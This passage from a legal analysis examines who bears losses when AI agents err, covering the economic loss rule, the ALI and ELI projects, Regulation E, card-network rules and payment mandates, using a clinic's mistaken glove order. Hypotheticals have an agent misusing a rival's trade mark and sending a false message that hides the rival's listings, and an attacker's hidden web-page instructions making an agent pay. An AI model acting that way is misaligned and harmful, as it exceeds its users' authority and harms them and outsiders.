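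Strict liability in the broader sense applies even when no one is at fault. American courts impose it on activities that stay dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting, but not on ordinary activities such as buying gloves.

### Why purely financial losses are different

Courts allow tort claims for injury and property damage much more readily than for lost money. American lawyers call the main restriction on claims for lost money the economic loss rule. The American Law Institute's restatement of torts on economic harm starts from the position that nobody has a general duty to avoid unintentionally causing financial loss. It then sets out exceptions, such as liability for careless professional advice.

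One form of the economic loss rule applies between parties to a contract. If a supplier's terms limit what a clinic can recover, the clinic generally cannot avoid the limit by suing in negligence for the same failure. Another form applies between strangers. In an English case from the 1970s, contractors digging up a road cut the power to a steelworks. The owners recovered for the metal spoiled in the furnace and the profit on it, but not for the profit on four further melts they could not make without electricity.

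Courts give two main reasons. First, businesses that deal with each other can negotiate who bears a risk and price it accordingly. Second, a single careless act can cause small financial losses to thousands of people, so a general duty could make liability almost unlimited. The first reason is fairly convincing for the clinic and its supplier, at least if the clinic had a choice of terms, but it doesn't apply to an outsider who never had a chance to negotiate. The second is a better reason to deny the outsider a claim, but it is weak if the error harmed only one identifiable business.

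English law makes an exception when one party has assumed responsibility to another. The Taskforce's draft gives two examples involving AI: professionals who use it and chatbots that make false statements.

A professional must act as a reasonable body of the profession would, and this standard changes as AI does. According to HSF Kramer, the Taskforce thinks a professional is likely to be in breach if they use a new AI system on client work without checking it first, or do not oversee its outputs at all. Telling the client about the AI does not excuse poor work. A professional can also be liable for failing to use AI if a reasonable colleague would have used it. The Taskforce accepts that AI is hard to check because it is opaque. Depending on the context, a court might decide that the professional could not reasonably have done more, or should not have used AI at all.

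Suppose the clinic had hired a purchasing consultant, who used an AI agent and sent the order for 1,000 boxes without reading it. The clinic could probably recover its $2,700 from the consultant, subject to their contract. If the clinic buys the same software directly, it has no professional to sue and must rely on the supplier's terms.

Liability for what a chatbot says is less certain. A claim for a careless misstatement generally requires that somebody made the statement "for or on behalf of" the defendant, and no English court has decided whether a chatbot can do that. The Taskforce notes the Canadian decision against Air Canada but thinks an English court would need more analysis to reach the same result. A claim is more likely to succeed if the chatbot's answers are predetermined, or if a company presents it as its authorised representative. For more autonomous chatbots, a better comparison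 may be with somebody who passes on information from another source. The defendant must also have assumed responsibility to the person who relied on the answer, which is much less likely for the developer of a general-purpose model than for one that built a tool for a known use. If the supplier's sales chatbot had assured the clinic that its AI agent could never exceed a quantity limit, the clinic would have a reasonable claim.

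### From the clinic to the supplier to the developer

Suppose the clinic pays $50 a month for its AI agent, and the supplier promises reasonable care and caps its liability at one year's fees. The clinic would have to show that a careful supplier would have done something differently, such as adding a check that compares each order's quantity with the user's limit. The lack of such a check seems a strong argument, because adding one is cheap and doesn't require understanding how the model works. Even if the clinic wins, the cap limits its recovery to $600, and it bears the other $2,100.

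The clinic must also take reasonable steps to limit its loss. If it could easily have sold the surplus at $7 a box instead of $6, a court would put the loss at $1,800. That makes no difference while the cap is $600, but it would matter if the supplier had accepted unlimited liability.

The supplier can try to pass the $600 on to the developer under the contract between them. It cannot pass on the $2,100, because it never had to pay it. Each limit in the chain therefore also protects the companies further up. The developer will probably have its own disclaimer, and can argue that the supplier should have built the quantity check. The developer, whose model misread the instruction, is therefore likely to pay nothing.

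The clinic might sue the developer directly, but they have no contract and the loss is purely financial. The developer trained a general-purpose model and had probably never heard of the clinic, so it is hard to say that it assumed responsibility for the clinic's purchases. The claim is even weaker if an attacker caused the order by hiding instructions in a web page. The Taskforce considers a company in the AI supply chain very unlikely to be responsible for someone else's deliberate misuse merely because it knew that misuse was possible.

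The answer changes if the harm is physical. Suppose the same AI agent also controls the clinic's refrigerator, raises the temperature by mistake and spoils $2,700 worth of vaccines. The loss and the developer's mistake are the same as before, but because the clinic's property has been damaged, the economic loss rule no longer bars a negligence claim against the developer. The clinic would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the loss.

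A supplier can fairly reply that a $50 subscription does not pay for insurance against every bad order, and that customers who want more protection can pay for it. The clinic could also have set a $1,000 spending limit on its payment card, which would have stopped a $9,000 order. This reply is stronger against large firms that negotiate their contracts than against a small clinic that accepted standard terms. It also assumes that the buyer knows how often the software fails, which the supplier is much better placed to know.

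### The American Law Institute's AI liability project

The American Law Institute's Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence, begun in October 2024, will not cover the glove order because the project is limited to physical harm. The Institute explained that other harms, such as copyright infringement, defamation and invasion of privacy, raise their own questions and have their own restatements. It has said it will consider later whether it needs a broader approach.

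Geistfeld now has a fellow Reporter, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School. According to the American Law Institute's project page, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the aim is to find principles for assigning responsibility that are grounded in existing tort law and will help courts, regulators and technologists. The many participants include judges, lawyers who represent injured people, consumer and privacy advocates, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as Abraham and Sharkey, whose own proposal appears below.

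Advisers and interested members of the American Law Institute met online on 26 June 2026 to discuss a draft. The Institute also refers to earlier drafts, but only members and project participants can read any of them. A draft at this stage is not the Institute's position.

Outsiders have to rely on the Reporters' public remarks. Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), a law firm's summary of a podcast interview, quotes Geistfeld as saying that the project seeks "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". He discussed whether AI is a product or a service, what reasonable care requires in testing, monitoring and guardrails, and how to divide responsibility among the developers of foundation models, the businesses that build on them, and end users. He added that courts have dealt with uncertain causation before, in cases about medicines, toxic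 substances and medical treatment.

The published summary mostly lists questions rather than answers. That is reasonable for unapproved drafts, but Ballard Spahr reports that the drafts are already starting to influence legal and academic debate. Companies with a seat in the project can follow and comment on text that may affect their liability, while a small firm that uses their software cannot read it unless it has a contact among the participants. The project includes lawyers who represent claimants, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

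The finished Principles could still affect the clinic indirectly. If they set out what careful testing of an AI agent involves, a court could use that standard to decide whether the supplier broke a contractual promise of reasonable care. They would not give the clinic a tort claim for its financial loss.

### One rule for AI or several

In *Untangling AI Liability* (February 2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue that scholars have overemphasized the difficulty of seeing inside AI. Many rules of tort law depend on whether the defendant acted reasonably or whether a product's design was defective, and a court can answer those questions without knowing how the software reached its output. They think it is harder to decide whether all AI should fall under the same rule.

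Abraham and Sharkey want negligence, product liability, strict liability or a statute to apply to AI according to the use and the type of harm. They consider it unworkable to treat all AI as a product, to treat all of it as a service, or to give all of it the kind of immunity that American internet platforms have for other people's posts. Their approach would reverse, for AI, tort law's movement over the centuries from many specific rules towards a more uniform standard of care.

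Applying different rules to different categories suits the clinic's two accidents quite well, because a bad purchase and a warm refrigerator raise different issues. One objection is the cost of litigating the category, since each side will argue for the one that favours it and a general-purpose AI agent can move between categories in a single afternoon. Abraham and Sharkey acknowledge the difficulty, and call it a critical question whether tort law can use such different approaches for what looks like one subject. Their case for objective standards also has limited value for the glove order, where the clinic's main obstacle is the type of loss it suffered and proving how the software worked is a secondary problem.

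Scholars disagree about strict liability. One widely held view is that companies that sell AI should pay for the harm it causes whether or not they were careless, since they can insure against it and victims often cannot prove fault. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, featured on the American Law Institute's blog about current projects, argues instead that wider liability would make it substantially more expensive to compensate injuries through insurance. On the same blog, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main rule for developing and releasing foundation models. The Institute notes that these posts do not necessarily represent its position.

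The insurance argument is serious, but it leaves out the losses of victims who cannot prove negligence. Somebody still has to insure against those losses or absorb them. Which arrangement is cheaper probably depends on the kind of harm. A supplier with 10,000 customers, for example, knows how often its software orders the wrong quantity and can spread the cost across subscriptions, whereas each clinic would have to guess the error rate.

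### Supplier liability in the European Law Institute's Model Rules

The European Law Institute has a rule for purely financial losses, but it applies only to consumers' AI agents. Its Model Rules cover suppliers' liability to people other than the consumer using the agent, and scale businesses' obligations to their size.

The woman's digital assistant ordered 100 boxes of gloves for her father when she wanted at most 10. If article 22 lets her out of the purchase, the trader has to take the gloves back, and it loses $270 if it can resell 90 boxes for only $6 each. The trader has no contract with the assistant's supplier, so without a rule on third parties it would face the same restrictions on recovering financial loss as the clinic. The Model Rules are meant to give it a claim against the supplier.

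The clinic gets nothing from these rules, and a trader can claim under them only if a legislature enacts them. But the Institute has drafted rules on a question that the Model Law leaves entirely to other law.

### When the loss falls on an outsider

The clinic now tells its AI agent to sell the 900 surplus boxes of gloves quickly. The agent finds that a well-known brand sells faster than the gloves' real one, so it lists the gloves on a marketplace under the well-known name. Customers buy from the clinic instead of the brand's owner, which loses $5,000 in sales.

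The rival is not a party to any of the contracts. Article 7 of the Model Law attributes the listing to the clinic, but only for the purposes of contracting with buyers. UNCITRAL hopes that its concepts may guide States on obligations outside contract, but States don't have to follow them. The European Law Institute's draft model terms for businesses, as Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner describe them, would set private rules between the parties, and the rival never agreed to any. The rival's loss is purely financial, so the American Law Institute's project excludes it and ordinary negligence law probably does too.

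The rival still has a good claim under trade mark law. In England and the United States, the owner of a registered trade mark can sue a seller that uses the mark on competing goods without proving that the seller was careless or meant to mislead, so nobody has to examine what the AI agent was trying to do. The clinic is the natural defendant because it ran the sale and put the goods on the market.

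A court compensates lost profit, not lost revenue, so the rival may recover less than $5,000. If the rival makes 30 cents on each dollar of sales, its loss is $1,500. It could ask for the clinic's profits instead, but the clinic bought the gloves at $9 and sold them at $6, so it made none. If the clinic pays the $1,500, its total loss rises to $4,200. The supplier's $600 cap may apply to both errors combined, which would leave the clinic with a loss of $3,600. The rival could also sue the supplier, but generally only if the supplier encouraged the infringement or knew about it.

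In a variation of this case, the AI agent leaves the brand alone but sends the marketplace a message that the rival has stopped making gloves. The marketplace's software hides the rival's listings for a week, and the rival again loses $5,000 in sales. The message does not infringe a trade mark, and it is probably not defamatory, because discontinuing a product is not disgraceful.

A human sales clerk who sent that message, knowing it was false, would have committed malicious falsehood in English law, or injurious falsehood in American law. The clinic would have been vicariously liable if the lie was part of the clerk's work. But the claimant generally has to prove that whoever made the statement knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, and no human at the clinic knew the message existed. The clinic can't be vicariously liable for the AI agent's message because the agent isn't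 a person, and the rule on financial loss is an obstacle to a negligence claim. The rival's best remaining argument is that the clinic was reckless in letting the software send messages unsupervised, which would be hard to prove if the software had behaved well until then.

Neither the contract texts nor the tort projects cover purely financial harm to outsiders, but the gap is narrower than it first appears. Specific laws, such as those on trade marks, already cover many of the ways one business can take another's customers. Where a rival would have had no claim over a human's honest mistake, it loses nothing when software makes the same mistake. The new problem arises when a firm uses software in place of a human who would have been liable because of what they knew. The UK Taskforce's draft considers financial harm, but it can only describe this gap, not close it, because its task is to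 explain existing law.

One remedy would be to make a firm liable for its AI agent whenever it would have been liable for a human employee who did the same thing. An expert group that advised the European Commission recommended a similar rule in 2019. Such a rule would stop firms from reducing their liability by automating jobs, but a court would have to decide what the imaginary employee knew. That is manageable for the message about the rival, since an employee who invented it would have known it was false, but much harder for mistakes that no human would make.

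An international text on the subject may come from UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation in Rome that drafts private-law instruments. Its 2026–2028 work programme includes a project called "Regulation of Digital Risks through Civil Liability Law" (UNIDROIT, 2025).

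## Model contract terms and payment rules

The clinic and the glove seller can agree in their supply contract who bears the loss when an AI agent orders too much, without waiting for a legislature, and courts generally enforce such agreements. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, the Model Law on Automated Contracting applies that procedure instead of its own rule. Payments already work largely this way. When a card payment goes wrong, regulations and the card networks' private rules determine whether the cardholder, a bank or the merchant bears the loss, even where there is no law on AI agents.

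### The European Law Institute's draft terms

In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (2026), the project's Reporters, Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Christian Twigg-Flesner, argue that contracts offer a more immediate solution than legislation, which will probably take time because legislators have other priorities. Their draft of 28 May 2026 contains four definitions and four terms. It covers only dealings between businesses, and terms for consumers are to follow.

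A buyer and a seller who trade regularly can put the terms in a framework agreement that governs all their later orders. An online marketplace can put them in its rules, where they govern the orders that users place with one another but not the marketplace's own dealings with its users. A marketplace that adopts the terms therefore decides how its users share losses without accepting any itself.

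The draft's title page describes it as a collaboration with UNCITRAL, but UNCITRAL's part is still modest. UNCITRAL's *Work programme of the Commission* (2026), a secretariat note from May, reported the Institute's invitation to work together and suggested that the Commission authorise the collaboration. At the session that ended on 10 July, the Commission instructed its secretariat to cooperate with the Institute and other expert bodies, according to ICLRC. UNCITRAL's staff can now help with the drafting, but State delegates have not negotiated the wording as they did for the Model Law.

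### Three definitions of an unexpected outcome

The Reporters call the definition of "unexpected outcomes" one of the most challenging aspects of automated contracting. On the broadest view, the phrase covers any serious malfunction, defect, outside interference or error. On the narrowest, it covers only behaviour that results from a system's ability to learn and that nobody can blame on a fault. The draft offers parties a choice of three tests:

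- Contract test: the action falls outside the parameters or purposes that the contract sets for the system.
- Expectation test: the parties could not reasonably have expected the action, given the type of system and its purposes under the contract.
- Settings test: the action departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set for the system in line with the contract.

The choice of test could decide the glove dispute. Under the contract test, the order for 1,000 boxes is unexpected only if the framework agreement limits quantities. If the agreement allows AI agents to buy medical supplies without such a limit, the clinic is bound. Under the settings test, the clinic's own limit of 100 boxes makes the order unexpected, even if the seller never saw that limit. A careful seller would refuse this test or insist on seeing the limits. The expectation test could favor either side, since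 the seller can argue that anyone who lets a language model place orders should expect an occasional wrong quantity.

### Four options on attribution

Under the draft's basic rule, each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does. The Reporters give four options for unexpected outcomes. In the table, the order for 1,000 boxes is assumed to meet whichever test the parties chose.

| Option | The clinic objects the next morning | The clinic says nothing and resells the surplus |
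|---|---|---|
| A: no legal effects | Not bound | Not bound under the term, though a court may treat the resale as acceptance |
| B: objection and joint review | Bound unless the seller agrees to release it | Bound |
| C: notice to reject or to accept | Not bound | Unclear, because the term requires notice but attaches no consequence to silence |
| D: notice or lose the protection | Not bound | Bound |

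Option B gives the clinic little more than a right to ask for release from the order. The clinic must notify the seller promptly, both sides review the order, and the clinic is released only if the seller agrees. A seller with a profitable order has little reason to agree unless it values the clinic's future business.

Option C has the opposite problem: it lets the clinic wait briefly to see which way the market moves. If the price of gloves rises to $12 a box, the clinic can accept the order and make $2,700 on the 900 surplus boxes. If the price falls to $6, the clinic can reject the order and leave the seller with the loss. The only limit is that the clinic must give prompt notice, and the draft does not define "prompt".

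The Reporters want the terms to reflect the substance of the Model Law, but options A, C and D favour the party whose system made the error more than the Model Law does. Article 8 protects that party only if the other side knew or should have known that the action was unexpected, while none of the four options depends on what the seller knew. The Model Law lets parties make their own arrangements, so the terms do not conflict with it, but a seller who signs them expecting the Model Law's balance of risk would be mistaken.

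Suppose the clinic and the seller choose option D and the settings test. The AI agent places its order at two in the morning, and a manager sees the confirmation at nine and emails the seller. The clinic gets out of the whole order, including the 100 boxes it wanted, which it has to order again. If the seller has already shipped the gloves, it has to get them back, and the draft has no term on who pays for the return. If the manager instead waits three weeks and resells the surplus at $6 a box, the notice comes too late and the clinic bears the $2,700 loss.

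Another term requires each party to set up its system to match any limits in the contract, and to warrant that it has done so. If the contract capped orders at 100 boxes and a clinic employee forgot to enter the cap, the clinic could avoid being bound by a larger order under the contract test but still owe the seller damages for breaking this promise.

### Systems the parties have not agreed to use

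The draft also lets the parties decide which automated systems may trade under their contract. They can list particular systems, set technical or functional requirements, or allow any suitable system. The Reporters call a permitted system "eligible" and offer three consequences for using any other:

- The contract does not cover the system's actions, so the ordinary law applies to them.
- The party using the system is in breach of contract.
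- That party bears the effects of the system's actions and must compensate the other party for any resulting loss. The parties can add that it may not plead an unexpected outcome.

The last of these would be harsh on the clinic if its supplier replaced the underlying model. The draft has no term on updates. If the contract lists the AI agent by name and version, the clinic could lose all protection against unexpected orders because of a change it didn't make and may not have noticed. Functional requirements would be safer because an updated system could still meet them.

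### A menu or a rule

Options A, C and D each need one of the three definitions, which makes nine combinations, and option B, which can work without a definition, adds a tenth. Some of these combinations put the loss from the glove order on the clinic, and others put it on the seller. The Reporters acknowledge that certain options "embody substantively different risk-allocating solutions" and warn parties to choose consistently.

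The European Law Institute's Council discussed an earlier draft in March, according to its *Draft Minutes of the ELI Council Meeting* (2026). The Institute's Scientific Director, Christiane Wendehorst, praised the document but said certain options were "drafted in a legislative style", and wondered whether parties would prefer more concrete templates. Another member, Michel Cannarsa, suggested a cooling-off period, such as a week in which a party could confirm its decision, but the May version doesn't include one. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, who is also the Institute's President, said the practicality of the approach needed further thought. The Council also discussed whether the terms could work like Incoterms, the short codes traders use to settle who pays for transport and who bears the risk of damage in transit.

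Incoterms also let parties choose among options, so offering a choice does not prove that experts disagree. But a trader who writes one of the Incoterms codes into a contract gets a complete answer. The draft terms do not yet provide one, since option B ends in a negotiation and option C doesn't settle what silence means. The options also do nothing for parties who never choose one, and those parties most need a default rule. The number of options, and how far apart their results are, suggests that the drafters have not agreed on who should bear the cost of an unexpected order, though that matters much less for two firms that read the options and pick one.

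### The European Commission's expert group

The European Commission is preparing a second set of terms. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission eyes expert group for model terms in AI-powered contracts*, reported broad support for non-binding instruments and caution among stakeholders about new binding rules. In April 2026, the Commission called for applicants to the expert group. The group was to address the validity of automated contracts, risk and liability, particularly for small and medium-sized firms.

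The Expert Group on AI Contracting began work in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts*. Its members, who include academics, business representatives and lawyers, are helping the Commission write model terms for all sectors and guidance on how to choose an AI contracting system. The terms are not yet available as of 5 December 2026. The Commission has invited businesses and lawyers to suggest priorities at two webinars, on 9 and 10 December. Speakers from the European Law Institute will lead the first, on model terms. The second, on choosing a system, will include speakers from Amazon and the web-hosting company GoDaddy.

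The Commission's model for the terms on AI contracting is its set of non-binding terms for data-access contracts, which an earlier expert group completed in April 2025. Those terms help firms comply with the Data Act, a binding EU regulation that required the Commission to recommend them, and could build on rights the Act had already created. No such law underlies the terms on AI contracting, so the new group will have to decide for itself how to divide losses between buyers and sellers, or leave the choice to the parties.

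### How Regulation E divides a loss

In the United States, Regulation E divides losses between consumers and their banks when money leaves an account by debit card or electronic transfer, depending mainly on whether the consumer authorised the transfer. Under the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss pays at most $50. Reporting later raises the limit to $500. A consumer who takes more than 60 days to report an unauthorised transfer shown on a bank statement can be liable for every later transfer that an earlier report would have prevented.

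These limits do not protect a consumer who gives a card or code to a relative or colleague who then exceeds the authority given. Under the official comment in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, the consumer is "fully liable" until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

A woman who wanted 10 boxes of gloves for her father linked her debit card to a digital assistant, which bought 100 boxes for $900. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and the assistant is neither. A court could therefore treat the payment as her own act, carried out with a tool. It could also treat the assistant's supplier, which is an organisation, as a person to whom she gave access and who exceeded her instructions. Either way, she would owe the full $900. The rules also count a transfer as unauthorised only if the consumer received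 no benefit from it, and she received the gloves. If a thief had spent the $900 with her stolen card and she had reported the loss promptly, she would owe at most $50.

Payments are harder to classify when an attacker manipulates an AI agent. Under the official comment, a transfer is unauthorised if somebody obtained the card from the consumer by fraud. But an attacker who hides instructions in a web page never obtains the card, and instead makes software that already has access to it pay. A court could extend the comment to this kind of fraud, but the wording doesn't clearly cover it.

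Regulation Z, a separate rule for credit cards, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority does not count as unauthorised. Whether an AI agent can have apparent authority is as uncertain here as in agency law. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that helps merchants contest disputed payments, found no guidance from the Bureau on AI agents under either regulation as of November 2026.

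Regulation E does not protect the clinic because it covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The Uniform Commercial Code has separate rules for business wire transfers.

### Card networks and their disputes

A cardholder who objects to a payment can ask the bank that issued the card for a reversal, called a chargeback. The merchant can contest it with evidence, such as proof that the customer approved the order. The card networks' rules for this process apply alongside Regulations E and Z.

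Chargeflow reports that the edition of Visa's rules dated 24 October 2026 requires a company whose AI agent makes payments to obtain the cardholder's consent, use only criteria that the cardholder defined, and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. The rules make the cardholder responsible for any action the company takes. Visa can disqualify a company from its programme for AI agents, but the rules contain no separate procedure for disputes over what an agent bought. Mastercard expanded its own programme in September without adding dispute rules.

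If the clinic had paid for the gloves with a Visa business card, through a company that these rules cover, the company would have broken Visa's rules by ordering ten times the permitted quantity. The clinic would still be responsible for the payment. It could dispute the charge under the existing procedure, but the seller would cite the rule on cardholder responsibility, and the clinic would probably bear the $2,700 loss.

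It is less clear how far this rule binds a cardholder who has no contract with Visa. Cardholders have obligations to the bank that issued the card, so to rely on Visa's rule against a customer, the bank would presumably need a matching clause in the card agreement. That clause could not raise a consumer's liability above the limits in Regulations E and Z.

### Signed mandates

Many of these disputes depend on proof of what the user authorised. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by the law firm Fenwick, notes that the current payment system may not be well suited to verifying that a user authorised an AI agent to make a particular payment. Several companies are writing protocols that supply this evidence by setting common technical rules for messages between AI agents, merchants and payment firms.

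Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates, digital records of what the user authorised. The user signs them electronically so that others can check who approved them and whether anyone has altered them. Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, in April 2026. The protocol is still in development, and a newer version supports purchases by an AI agent while the user is absent. Mastercard and Google have developed a similar record called Verifiable Intent. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, published a draft framework for payments by AI agents in September. These specifications produce evidence, but other rules determine how losses are divided.

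A mandate could still have prevented the glove dispute. The clinic wanted at most 100 boxes at no more than $10 each, so it could have signed a mandate for up to $1,000. If the seller's software or the clinic's bank had compared the $9,000 order with the mandate, the payment would have failed.

The protection depends on how accurately the mandate records the user's wishes. If the AI agent misreads the instruction and prepares a mandate for 1,000 boxes, and a busy manager approves it with a fingerprint, the clinic has signed for the mistake it wants to dispute and is in a worse position than it would be without a mandate. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched on 13 November 2026 for some American subscribers, asks the user to approve every payment with a check such as face recognition. This reduces surprise purchases, but users who approve without reading will find it harder to claim later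 that a purchase was a mistake.

### Outsiders, consumers and weaker parties

The Reporters accept that their attribution term does not affect third parties. The clinic's terms with the seller therefore give the clinic no claim against the supplier of its AI agent, and they give no rights to an outsider such as the rival brand owner.

Consumer law limits these terms when one side is an individual. The Reporters note that they would have to adjust the terms for consumers, because EU law does not enforce unfair terms against consumers. In the United States, the Future of Privacy Forum reports that courts may refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all responsibility on the user if they find it unconscionable. Under Regulation E, the liability a bank sets for a consumer by agreement can be lower than the regulation's limits but not higher. In the EU, the Digital Fairness Act that the Commission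 proposed on 11 November 2026 would preserve consumers' rights even when they let an AI agent buy without confirmation.

Businesses have less protection. If the glove seller is a national distributor, it will probably write the framework agreement, and a small clinic will get whichever option the distributor prefers. A distributor that sells through a web shop with fixed prices faces little risk from its own system, so it would leave out any exception for unexpected outcomes or choose option B. Negotiation protects the clinic only if it can afford to buy elsewhere.

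Supporters of model terms can reply that standard terms produce the practice that later codes record. One example is the rules banks use for letters of credit, which are promises to pay a seller who presents the right documents. The International Chamber of Commerce has published those rules since 1933, and the Uniform Commercial Code now requires a bank that issues a letter of credit to observe the standard practice of banks that regularly issue them. The European Law Institute similarly hopes that lawmakers and regulators will use its terms on AI agents as a benchmark, according to its project page.

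Banks had good reason to write letter-of-credit rules that were fair to both sides, because the same bank issues a letter of credit one day and collects on another bank's letter the next. By contrast, a marketplace or software supplier is almost always on the same side of a dispute over an AI agent's order, so a code that recorded its standard terms would turn its bargaining power into law. The menu could help legislatures avoid this if the Institute or the Commission collected figures on which options firms choose. If buyers and sellers of similar size mostly chose option D, a legislature would have reasonable evidence for making it the default rule. If option B appeared mainly in contracts that large sellers wrote for small buyers, that would be a reason not to copy it.

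## How uniform acts and model laws on new technology fared with legislatures

If a legislature made option D the default rule for orders like the clinic's, it would be deciding which of two businesses bears a loss. Legislatures may well avoid such decisions. If so, many would adopt a drafted text that only removes an obstacle, such as a rule that a contract must be on paper, but few would adopt one that divides losses between organised groups. The fourteen texts below, which expert bodies have offered legislatures since 1989, allow a rough test of this idea.

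### Fourteen texts and their enactments

UNCITRAL's secretariat lists the laws it knows to be based on, or influenced by, each of its model laws. The list for the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce includes the American states that have passed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, because the act draws on the same principles. The secretariat keeps similar lists for the model laws on electronic signatures and on electronic transferable records, which are digital versions of documents, such as bills of lading, that entitle the holder to goods or money.

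| Text | Main job | Enactments | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Commercial Code Article 4A (1989) | Decides who pays when a bank wire goes wrong | All 50 states | Most by the mid-1990s |
| UNCITRAL Model Law on Electronic Commerce (1996) | Gives electronic messages the same standing as paper | 88 States, 171 jurisdictions | Earliest listed law 1999, latest 2025 |
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999) | Does the same for American contracts and records | 49 states | 38 by the end of 2001, the last in 2021 |
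| Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (1999) | Sets rules for software and data licences | 2 states | Both in 2000 |
| UNCITRAL Model Law on Electronic Signatures (2001) | Tests whether an electronic signature is reliable | 40 States, 42 jurisdictions | Latest in 2024 |
| UN Convention on electronic communications (2005) | Applies similar rules to international contracts | 21 parties | In force from 2013 |
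| Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (2015) | Lets executors and trustees deal with online accounts | More than 40 states | Most by the end of 2017 |
| Uniform Regulation of Virtual-Currency Businesses Act (2017) | Licenses firms that hold or exchange virtual currency | Louisiana; a few others borrowed parts | Louisiana in 2020 |
| UNCITRAL Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records (2017) | Makes digital bills of lading and similar documents valid | 13 States | 2018 to 2025 |
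| Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act (2019) | Makes a company the legal driver of a self-driving car | None known | |
| Uniform Personal Data Protection Act (2021) | Imposes duties on firms that hold personal data | None known | |
| UNCITRAL Model Law on identity management and trust services (2022) | Gives legal effect to digital identity checks | None reported | |
| Uniform Commercial Code amendments (2022) | Set rules for transferring digital assets | About 30 states | From 2023; New York in December 2025 |
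| UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) | Covers contracts that automated systems make | None reported | |

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act spread fastest of the contract texts. Two states passed it in 1999, 22 in 2000 and 14 in 2001. Illinois was the last to pass it, in 2021, and New York still relies on its own statute.

More States have copied wording from the 2005 Convention than have joined it. It came into force in March 2013, more than seven years after it opened for signature, and the International Trade Centre's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* lists only seven ratifications by 2015. UNCITRAL (2023) counted 18 parties, and El Salvador, Iran and Thailand joined in 2025. But more than 30 States have copied parts of the Convention into their own statutes, according to the notes to UNCITRAL's list for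 the 1996 Model Law. Australia is one of them and has never joined the treaty, so its parliament can change the copied rules without other States' agreement.

### Whether any State has enacted the 2024 Model Law

No State appears to have enacted the Model Law on Automated Contracting. UNCITRAL (2025) recorded no enactments of it during 2024. In its annual report for 2025, UNCITRAL (2026) listed enactments of only three model laws, on transferable records, cross-border insolvency and electronic commerce. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of 1 September has no column for the Model Law. The missing column is weak evidence on its own, but together the three documents make an unnoticed enactment unlikely.

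Just over two years is a short time for a text of this kind. The earliest law on UNCITRAL's list for the 1996 text dates from 1999, although the list leaves out some early statutes that have since been replaced. The 2022 Model Law on digital identity has had longer but has been adopted no more widely. A draft Indian bill contains detailed rules on digital identity, and Trade Treasury Payments' *The legal void in digital trade* quotes a view that India could become the first country to adopt the 2022 Model Law.

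Countries are more likely to enact the 2024 rules through another document, the Commonwealth's Model Law on Digital Trade. The Commonwealth, an association of 56 countries, adopted it in September 2025 to replace its 2002 model law on electronic transactions. The new model law combines UNCITRAL's texts on electronic commerce, so a country can enact them all in one bill (Atkinson 2026).

Sections 14 to 16 of the Commonwealth Secretariat's *The Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade and Guide to Enactment* (2025) cover automated contracts, unexpected actions and attribution. The attribution rule closely follows article 7 of UNCITRAL's 2024 text, but the rule on unexpected actions differs a little from article 8. UNCITRAL's version protects the clinic if the seller knew, or should have known, that the clinic did not expect the order. The Commonwealth version also protects the clinic if the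 seller should have known that the clinic *could not reasonably have expected* it. That may be easier to prove, because the clinic wouldn't have to show that the seller had any insight into the clinic's plans. The published rule also has a closing square bracket but no opening one, so a reader cannot tell that UNCITRAL made the provision optional. A parliamentary drafter who copies the section could enact the rule without realising there was a choice.

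St Kitts and Nevis is the first member country to begin adopting the Commonwealth text, according to Atkinson. Its national consultation began on 24 November 2025 (Commonwealth Secretariat, *Commonwealth supports St Kitts and Nevis to launch national consultation*, 2025). At the end of March 2026 the government was still checking a study of the gaps in its existing laws (Commonwealth Secretariat, 2026). In June the Commonwealth Secretariat was looking for a consultant to write a national policy and a separate Digital Trade Bill within twelve weeks, but the tender's summary did not name the government they were for. A bill based on the Commonwealth text could reach a parliament in 2027, and it would contain the attribution rule for AI agents unless the drafter took it out.

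Small countries already enact UNCITRAL texts in bundles. Paraguay in 2021, Papua New Guinea in 2022 and Timor-Leste in 2024 each adopted the texts on electronic commerce, signatures and transferable records in a single year. If the 2024 rules spread this way, the number of enactments will show how many countries wanted a digital trade law, but very little about how many considered who should be responsible for an AI agent's order. By contrast, *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, notes that Canada has not adopted any UNCITRAL model law on electronic commerce since the first.

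### The software act that states passed laws against

In July 1999 the Uniform Law Commission approved two acts on electronic business. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is now law in 49 states, while the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act is law in two, Virginia and Maryland.

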